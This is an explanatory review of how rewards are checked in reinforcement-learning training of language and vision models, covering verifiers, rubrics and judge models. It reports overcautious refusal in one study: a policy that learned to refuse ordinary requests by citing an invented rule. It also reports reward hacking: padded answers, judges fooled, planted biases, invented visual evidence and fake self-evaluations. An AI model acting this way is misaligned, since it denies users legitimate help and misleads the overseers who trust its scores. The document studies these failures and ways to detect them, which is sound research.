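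| Reward during training | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2 / 47.1 | 48.2 / 47.1 | 48.2 / 47.1 |
| Rule | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.1 / 58.9 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
| Model verifier (general-verifier) | 58.6 / 58.4 | 53.8 / 54.0 | 58.1 / 59.0 |
| Model verifier (prompted Qwen2.5-7B) | 58.1 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 54.5 | 58.0 / 63.3 |
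| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

These results show more directly than the headline comparison when a model verifier is worth its cost. After training on easy-to-check problems, using a model verifier made almost no difference to scores on ordinary tests. After training on hard-to-check problems, the policy trained with the rule scored slightly below its starting point on those tests, while the prompted Qwen model raised the policy's score by more than seven points. HERO scored highest in every column, but when trained on the mixture it beat the prompted model by less than a point.

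HERO's bands appear to matter more than the quality of its reward model. On HardVerify-Math, HERO scored 73.2, while adding the two rewards with fixed weights scored 60.2 to 61.4, about the same as the rule alone (61.0). Replacing HERO's 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one lowered its score to 71.4.

Using the reward model alone was unreliable on hard-to-check problems. The average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. On easy-to-check problems, accuracy held at about 80%, possibly because the reward model had been trained on problems with easily checked answers.

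### Counting the calls

Suppose a training step produces 4,096 responses and the rule rejects 60% of them. A hybrid that sends only the rejected responses to the model makes about 2,460 model calls, compared with 4,096 for a model verifier used alone. If the policy improves until the rule rejects only 30%, the hybrid needs about 1,230. The hybrid saves the fewest calls on the hardest questions, where the rule rejects nearly every response and most model calls only confirm that the answer is wrong.

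The time per call depends on how the model runs. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which studies deployed models rather than training, measured 3.16 seconds per call for a 7-billion-parameter judge, about 10,000 times as long as an exact match. Making 2,460 such calls one after another would take more than two hours, but training systems process many calls at once on many processors. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Gemma 4 26B took about 0.51 seconds of one H100 GPU's time to grade a medical answer against a rubric, which takes longer than comparing two answers. At that rate, the 2,460 calls need about 21 GPU-minutes, or 39 seconds if spread evenly over 32 GPUs, the number Huang and colleagues used. Grading all 4,096 responses would take 65 seconds.

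Hosted models differ far more in price than in the number of tokens they process. On the same medical grading task, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* estimates a cost per 1,000 responses of $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, with one criterion per call, and $0.45 for Gemma 4 26B, with up to three criteria per call. Opus processed about four times as many tokens and cost almost 300 times as much. At those rates, each training step with 2,460 gradings would cost about $328 with Opus and $1.11 with Gemma.

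A developer can also run the model on just a sample of the rule's rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of them to a small verifier, estimates how often the rule is wrong and adjusts the policy's update accordingly. In the example, that would take about 246 calls. With real verifiers, the method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule alone, similar to the gains from the full hybrids.

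The overheads of 6% and 25.7% come from training runs with 7-billion-parameter policies. A larger policy takes longer to generate its responses, while the verifier's workload stays the same, so the relative overhead should shrink as policies grow.

### Rewarding the policy's own probability

Two methods avoid a separate checker altogether. In VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. The justification is short. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y^*$ the reference. If the policy $\pi$ samples an answer $y$ and an exact-match rule scores it, the average reward for that reasoning is

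$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If the reference answer is 77 and the policy would give it in 60% of attempts after a given chain of reasoning, VeriFree gives a reward of 0.6. An exact-match check would give 1 or 0, depending on the sampled answer. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's is less noisy, and the only extra work is computing the probability of the reference answer.

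The method also shares the weakness of exact matching. If the reference is "1/2" and the policy assigns probability 0.4 to "1/2" and 0.5 to the equivalent "0.5", the reward is 0.4 although the policy would be right 90% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly. Tao and colleagues describe VeriFree's results as on par with those of methods that use a verifier.

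RLPR averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, whereas VeriFree in effect multiplies them. Multiplication penalises long answers heavily. If a policy gives each of five tokens a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.33, while the mean is 0.8. But the mean can stay high despite a decisive mistake. If four tokens have a probability of 0.9 and a crucial fifth has 0.01, the mean is still 0.72.

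Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, RLPR's reward scored a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for a rule. They add that probability rewards like this one still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. Probability rewards are therefore a serious alternative where answers are short phrases that rules handle badly, but they still need a trustworthy reference answer for every question.

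### Rewarding agreement

Majority voting needs no reference answer. The policy answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every response that matches it gets the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and so correctly received no reward. But whenever the label is wrong, every rewarded response is wrong too, so the update favours an error even if most responses in the group were scored correctly.

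Short runs can still work. In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, although Gupta and Joshi warn that the model's earlier training data may have included the test questions. In long runs on full training sets, every self-generated reward that another study examined had collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. The policy can raise its reward simply by making its answers more consistent. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another, response accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

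A limited amount of outside checking can prevent this. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the policy votes as before, and a system then tries to prove the majority answer in Lean, which takes one check per question instead of one per response. Gupta and Joshi report that one model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. The check has a precision of 84.5% because the translation into Lean can be wrong.

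The proofs are slow to check. With 128 questions per step, *JURY-RL* reports that a step early in a run takes about 100 seconds of training and 200 seconds of Lean checking, compared with a total of 180 seconds when a language model judges the majority answer. Tripling the basic step time makes little sense when reference answers are available and a rule can compare them in almost no time. It is more reasonable when there are no reference answers and the run may otherwise collapse.

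Cheaper outside checks have also helped. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another, only 25% to 39% of the answers a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Weighting votes by its verdicts still beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the answers it rejected made training worse.

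## How are open-ended answers scored?

Even majority voting requires each response to end in an answer short enough to compare. Medical advice, essays and research summaries have no such answer, and two good responses to the same request may have almost no sentences in common. For these tasks, developers usually have a judge model check the response against a rubric written for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

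When a rubric lists faults as well as merits, developers either subtract points for each fault in an answer or award points for each fault it avoids. The choice makes no difference under GRPO, because the two scores differ only by a constant and a scale factor that are fixed for each prompt, and GRPO's normalisation removes both.

### Scoring a short medical answer

Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle at home, and the policy replies: "Rest the ankle and ice it for up to 20 minutes at a time. If you can't put weight on it, see a doctor, because it may be broken." A padded version of this reply adds: "Sprains cause pain, swelling and bruising. Consult a healthcare provider before taking any action."

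| Criterion | Weight | Short response | Padded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises resting and icing the ankle | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says to get medical care if the ankle can't bear weight | 5 | Met | Met |
| Lists at least three symptoms of a sprain | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Advises seeing a healthcare provider before taking any action | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 10/15 = 0.67 | 15/15 = 1.00 |

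The extra text doesn't help the user, who can already see and feel the symptoms, and its last sentence conflicts with the advice to ice the ankle at home. But if one response in a group of eight includes the padding, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven short ones each get −0.38. The padded response could also include the false claim that every sprain heals within three days and keep its perfect score, because no criterion covers that claim. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives very similar criteria as typical examples from its medical training rubrics.

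### What does a rubric add?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubric rewards on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A language model used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen2.5-7B's responses during GRPO training. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and code added up the weights. In another, which did better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

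That second version beat a judge with no rubric or reference answer by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain was up to 7%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than criteria written for each question.

A smaller experiment separated the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

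| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference | 35.9% |

Writing the rubric with a reference answer improved results by 3.9 points. A rubric written without one was only 0.3 points better than showing the judge the reference answer. So much of a rubric's value seems to come from the expert knowledge it gives the judge, and a developer who has reference answers but no rubrics already has most of the benefit. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* likewise found that reference answers from frontier models made weaker judges substantially more accurate.

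GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the trained policies in the main HealthBench comparison, so a policy that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would have done better on the test even if its answers were no better. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because it is multiple choice, and the gain there was much smaller.

Policies scored 37.2% with or without criteria that penalise mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the models writing these criteria are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the penalties rarely apply.

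Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a project that used verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. The mixture worked better than either reward alone.

### A less accurate judge that trained better policies

A checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no questions about whether a response does what the user asked. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses checklists written for 130,000 real user requests. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote each checklist by listing the ways that several responses of varying quality could fail, and it gave each item a weight. The same model scored new responses on each item from 0 to 100. Where a short program could check an item, such as whether a word appears,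 the researchers averaged the program's result with the model's score.

The researchers compared this checklist scorer with two specialised reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on RewardBench's pairs of responses. It did worse than Skywork in all three categories where both had a reported score, including reasoning (88.5% versus 98.1%) and safety (71.4% versus 93.0%). It beat ArmoRM in only one of four categories. The researchers then used each scorer to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

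| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 33.5 | 51.3 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 55.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
| Same 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 28.8 | 51.0 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 54.6 |

Only checklists improved all five scores. They did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a response follows detailed instructions. Skywork did better on the other two, which test general helpfulness, so the paper's title overstates the result. A cleaner comparison removes the checklist but keeps the same judge model and number of samples, and this lowered every score. The program checks don't explain the whole difference, because checklists without them still reached 73.8 on FollowBench.

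RewardBench therefore predicted poorly which scorer would train the better policy. One likely reason is that it tests general preferences, including safety, which the checklists weren't designed to cover. The checklists direct the judge to the details of the user's request, which is what the first three benchmarks measure.

In this experiment, the starting model wrote two responses to each request, the scorer ranked them once, and the policy learned from the fixed pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO). Unlike in GRPO training, the policy could not keep trying new responses and learning from their scores. Even so, some early models wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers fixed this by adding to every checklist a maximum-weight question about whether the response addressed the request directly and without irrelevant material.

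Grading also took far longer than training. The judge scored every item 25 times, which took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while training took about three hours. Scoring each item five times instead cut grading to 40 hours and kept most of the gain.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

The score in the ankle example can be wrong because of the judge or because of the rubric. If the response lists only pain and swelling but the judge marks "at least three symptoms" as met, a better judge would mark it as unmet. If the response claims that every sprain heals in three days, a better judge using the same rubric would still give it full marks, because the rubric has no criterion for accuracy.

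*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the two problems separately. The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses against the same rubrics. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

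| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medical / science) | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Newly met criteria that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Newly met criteria that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality on a 7-point scale, judged without a rubric (medical / science) | −2.26 / −1.65 | −0.95 / −0.31 |

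With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, most of the policy's apparent gains by the end of training were not real. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise on the medical questions. HealthBench scores showed a similar pattern, peaking at 29.3% at step 200 and falling to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, they reached 31.6% by step 450.

The trend in the rejected share is more informative than its level. The level overstates the judge's general error rate, because a criterion that changes from unmet to met between two checks is more likely than most to be borderline. The panel also isn't clearly better than the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 80.2 on a measure of agreement with medical experts, while the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be disagreements between equally good judges.

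In 36.0% of 53,447 errors, the training judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response had implied or left out, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, with nearly the same proportions of the three types.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and the score it gave on difficult HealthBench prompts rose to 72%. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A constant difference in strictness could explain a gap between the two judges, but not why one score fell while the other rose. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per token, which is why developers are tempted to train with the cheaper judge.

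### What a better judge can't fix

To look for omissions, the Scale AI researchers compared the starting model with the policy trained on medical questions under GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their ratings show what the policy had gained and lost:

| Rating out of 7, without a rubric | Starting model | Trained policy |
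|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics made this outcome likely because criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the share of safety disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Responses that met more of the inclusion criteria also contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Longer responses therefore seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

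The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. For judging without a rubric, the researchers told them to consider conciseness and to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These standards are reasonable, but they favour the starting model, and human readers might have preferred it less strongly. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain this way.

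The stronger judge reduced the loss of overall quality by more than half (first table) because it removed most of the judge errors. The remaining loss is consistent with missing criteria. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight penalises errors or unwanted content, the same trained policy lost only 0.24 points overall. This suggests that such criteria track quality better, though no policy in this experiment was trained on those rubrics. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from theory, that it matters most whether the reward can distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. The ankle rubric can't do this, since it gives the padded response 1.00 with or without the false claim.

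The Scale AI team also found a way to decide when to stop training without a panel. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely the policy was to write them with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. The method measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

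### When the stronger judge is fooled too

These experiments use a stronger judge to detect gaming, which works only if the gamed answers don't also score well with that judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B's scores as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them, on a scale from 0 to 9, for general requests. Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others first wrote out reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

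Policies trained with the direct judges earned nearly the maximum reward while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger direct judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall, and giving the largest one a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for each request didn't prevent it. Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B as their training reward rose. This difference didn't show up in tests on stored responses, where the 14-billion-parameter direct judge with rubrics and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well (89.7 and 89.3, out of 100 for perfect agreement).

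But when the researchers inspected 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. It consistently cited an invented rule against answering and added text made to look like a favourable evaluation of the refusal. GPT-OSS-120B kept giving such responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behaviour.

The policy's responses also fooled GPT-4.1, which judges the creative writing part of Arena-Hard by comparing each response with one from a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6%, above the 85.2% of Google's Gemini 2.5.

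The small judges probably acquired this weakness when they learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without that imitation produced the usual pattern, in which the policy's training reward rose while its score from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Imitation made the small judge so similar to GPT-OSS-120B that a policy could fool both in the same way, so the gap in scores that had exposed gaming in the Scale AI experiments never appeared. A panel of judges should be harder to fool, although Kohli found that judges' errors are correlated even across developers. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, so this experiment doesn't show whether the trick would have worked on models from several developers.

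Reasoning judges also required a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues ran the judge on 32 A100 GPUs, as many as they used to train the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours. Cutting the judge's average reasoning from 982 tokens to 43 saved compute but led to more of the usual reward hacking.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Researchers can avoid relying on a stronger judge by planting a bias themselves, so they know exactly what the policy might exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed called CHERRL to do this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature. The researchers train the policy on the sum and record both parts.

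Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. Six of the eight runs led to reward gaming. The researchers counted gaming as starting at the step when the bonus from the planted bias had clearly raised the reward and the favored feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of gaming |
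|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | A particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad responses before gaming began. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Features with low ratios took longest to spread. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad responses at first, so the rubric score slowed its spread. Rewarding good responses didn't slow the spread of a harmless word that was about equally common in both. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

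Once the policy had found a feature, the feature spread faster if the model could produce it easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the required format only 66% of the time. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly after gaming began.

Gaming the reward sometimes left the policy worse than before training. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8% on HealthBench before training. It reached 47.4% after training without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1% when self-praise earned a bonus.

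Wang and colleagues then built an agent to detect when gaming begins, using training logs. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting, counts how often it appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. Its best version found gaming in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of the format run, where gaming began gradually. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model it used.

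Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed gaming in three of the six runs. A blessing at the end of a medical answer looks harmless on its own, and only a comparison over time shows that it is becoming more common. Every run contained gaming and only one planted bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it could distinguish several biases at once.

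## How are visual answers and generated images checked?

A vision-language model reads an image and answers in text, so code can often compare its answer with human labels from older computer-vision datasets. Images from a text-to-image model usually have no reference to match, because many different images could correctly show "a photo of a cow".

### Scoring a box

To locate an object, the policy writes the coordinates of a rectangle around it. Hardly any response will match the annotator's rectangle to the pixel, so the checker measures how far the two overlap. The standard measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area that boxes $A$ and $B$ share by the total area they cover:

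$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Two 10-by-10 boxes, one shifted 5 units to the right of the other, share an area of 50 and together cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 50/150, or about 0.33. With a shift of 2 units, they share 80 and cover 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or about 0.67.

The developer still has to turn this number into a reward. *Youtu-VL* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, gives the full reward for an IoU of 0.5 or more and a reward proportional to the IoU below that. Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, use a quantised rule that gives 1 for an IoU of 0.7 or more, the IoU itself between 0.4 and 0.7, and 0 below 0.4.

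| Shift of a 10-by-10 box | IoU | Youtu-VL's rule | Quantised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.43 | Partial | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.33 | Partial | 0 |
| 8 | 0.11 | Partial | 0 |

Under GRPO, the rules help at different stages of training. When all of a policy's boxes fall below 0.4, the policy learns nothing from the quantised rule, but Youtu-VL's rule still gives its better attempts a higher reward. Once all the boxes reach 0.5, Youtu-VL's rule gives them the same reward and so no longer trains the policy to tighten them, while the quantised rule keeps rewarding improvement up to 0.7.

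GRPO can magnify trivial differences between graded rewards, as it can with small format rewards. If seven boxes in a group have an IoU of 0.60 and the eighth has 0.61, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. *Youtu-VL* therefore discards groups whose rewards vary by less than a set threshold.

Box rewards can work with little data. Köksal and Alatan trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 satellite examples, 44 of which required a box as the answer. The share of its boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 9.5% to 51.7%, compared with 61.8% after training on 2,000 examples. After training on a single box example, the share was 8.5%, but accuracy at classifying satellite scenes rose from 48.8% to 76.8%. The single example evidently improved something other than box placement, perhaps the model's ability to answer in the required format.

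### Counts, text and points

For tasks with several objects, *Youtu-VL* uses mean average precision, a standard detection score that falls with both missed objects and false alarms. Predicted objects whose class isn't in the annotation count as false alarms, so the policy can't raise its reward by listing every class it can name. For counting, *Youtu-VL* gives an exact-match reward when the number is small and partial credit based on relative error when it is large. With exact match alone, an answer of 190 for a crowd of 200 would get zero, the same as an answer of 20, even though it is off by only 5%.

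In text recognition, the model's reading of a short text, such as a shop sign, has to match the annotation exactly. Exact matching would reject a whole document or table over one wrong character, so the reward for these depends on edit distance, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

Pointing is tricky to score because any spot on a mug is a correct answer to "point to the mug", while "point to all the mugs" requires exactly one point on each. *PointRL* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward from existing boxes, outlines and object labels, which the policy never sees. A point inside the target scores 1. A point at distance $d$ outside it scores $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, capped at 0.70 or lower to keep near misses well below hits. For most tasks $\sigma$ is 40 pixels, so a miss by 20 pixels would score 0.88 without the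 cap.

The checker then pairs points with targets, using each at most once, in the way that gives the highest total score. Half of the reward is local. It averages the total score per predicted point and the total score per target. The other half multiplies the score per target by a penalty for a wrong count and a penalty for points less than 5 pixels apart. With the published settings and three mugs in the picture, the rewards work out as follows:

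| Response | Local part | Global part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point on each mug | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three correct points and one far from any mug | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Two correct points, one mug missed | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Three points close together on one mug | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Some instructions, such as "point to the face of the person that the current point is on", include a starting point. A policy could earn partial credit by repeating this point, which is already near the target. The checker therefore limits the reward to 0.25 if a response stays near the starting point and misses every target.

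Training on 1,647 examples with the full reward raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on Point-Bench, a pointing benchmark, from 56.1% to 65.6%. Training with the distance score alone raised it to 60.2%, and adding a term for coverage of the targets raised it to 62.4%. The additional reward terms made little difference to counting, where the model scored 59.2% with the distance score alone and 60.7% with the full reward. These results come from single runs, and Su and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from small differences between them.

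### Where a model steps in

Science and mathematics questions about diagrams have the same awkward answer formats as text-only questions. *Youtu-VL* handles them with a hybrid verifier. For general questions about images and charts, a language model alone compares the answers. For complex instructions, a judge scores the response using a rubric and a reference answer.

The developers also removed questions that a policy could often get right by guessing, such as multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A random guess between two options receives the full reward half the time.

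### Right answers without looking

A checker that compares only the final answer with a reference doesn't use the image, so it can't distinguish a policy that read a chart from one that guessed and invented the evidence. For a question about a banana's colour, "yellow" will usually earn the reward even with the image removed. Filtering out such easy guesses doesn't solve the problem, because the checker still doesn't use the image.

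In an experiment on charts, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found a response in which the policy gave the correct answer but supported it with visual details that weren't in the chart. When the reward covered only the format of the response, the reward grew to 4.7 times its initial value, while accuracy grew to only 1.1 times its initial value.

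The researchers' main experiment paired images with requests that the model should refuse if they were risky and answer otherwise. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes with three rewards. The first scored the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The second added keyword matching against a reference answer. The third also rewarded mentions of visual evidence, again checked by keywords, and penalised invented details. The table shows the share of responses that Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, classified as gaming the reward.

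| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Yao and colleagues call the reward in the top row "outcome-only", but it doesn't check whether the answer is correct. The high rates in that row come from rewarding refusals, so they aren't evidence against answer checks. Even a crude answer check lowers the rates, as the second row shows. With this check, the average response at 32 billion parameters improved, but the judge still rated 26.4% of responses worse than those of the model before reinforcement learning.

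Rewarding evidence increased gaming at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. A policy can pass a keyword check by naming objects that are likely to be in the picture, so the extra reward was another one it could exploit.

On the chart task, the researchers instead had a vision-language model check the evidence, and the share of gaming fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the verifier's reliability matters more than the amount of visual information in the reward. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the task and the verifier. The chart experiment also used Qwen3-VL-235B as both the training judge and the standard for detecting gaming, so the policy may have partly learned what that model accepts.

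### Penalising false claims about the image

A process reward model for images has an advantage over one for mathematics because many steps in visual reasoning are claims, such as "the truck is left of the white car", that it can check against the picture without following the rest of the argument.

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model called Perceval in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*. They collected imperfect responses from a small vision-language model, mostly to questions about finding objects in large images, and had a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the false claims. They then trained Perceval to reproduce these annotations. Perceval compares each claim in a response with the image and outputs the exact wording of the false ones, which code then finds in the response.

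During GRPO training, the rule-based answer check still sets the advantage $A_i$ of the whole response. Perceval lowers it for the tokens inside false claims:

$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha \, m_{i,t} \, |A_i|$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to a false claim and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls the strength of the penalty. In a group of eight responses with two correct, tokens in a false claim get +1.56 instead of +1.73 if the response is correct, and −0.64 instead of −0.58 if it is wrong.

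So when a response has the right answer, the update still reinforces a false claim in it, but 10% less than the words around it. Since $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, no setting makes the false claim's advantage negative. If every response in the group gets the same verdict, all the advantages are zero and Perceval's findings have no effect.

Even this mild correction seems to help. On V*, a test of finding small objects in 191 detailed images, the 3-billion-parameter policy scored 83.2% with Perceval and 80.1% with plain GRPO, a difference of six images. The 7-billion-parameter policy gained 2.1 points. Both sizes also gained about three points on a set of visual mathematics problems, although Perceval wasn't used in the mathematics training. Each size scored slightly lower on one other benchmark.

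A stronger penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.3) lowered the smaller policy's V* score to 78.5%, below its score with plain GRPO. Min and colleagues think this happened because Perceval flags whole phrases, so a heavy penalty also discourages the harmless words in them.

The researchers' test for gaming is weak. The share of responses that Perceval flagged fell during training and then levelled off, and they argue that the share would have kept falling if the policy were learning to deceive Perceval. But a policy could learn to phrase some false claims in ways Perceval misses while still making others that it catches. Only an independent check of the unflagged responses could rule that out.

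### Four kinds of reward for generated images

A text-to-image policy responds with an image. Some policies generate the image token by token, so GRPO applies as it does to text. Others start from random noise and refine it in steps. The Flow-GRPO method makes those steps partly random so that the policy can sample a varied group of images for each prompt.

Developers mostly reward generated images with learned models, each covering part of what makes an image good. An object detector checks whether the requested objects are present. Text recognition reads the words in the image and compares them with the words in the prompt. A preference model predicts which image people would like, and a vision-language judge answers questions about the image or gives it a score.

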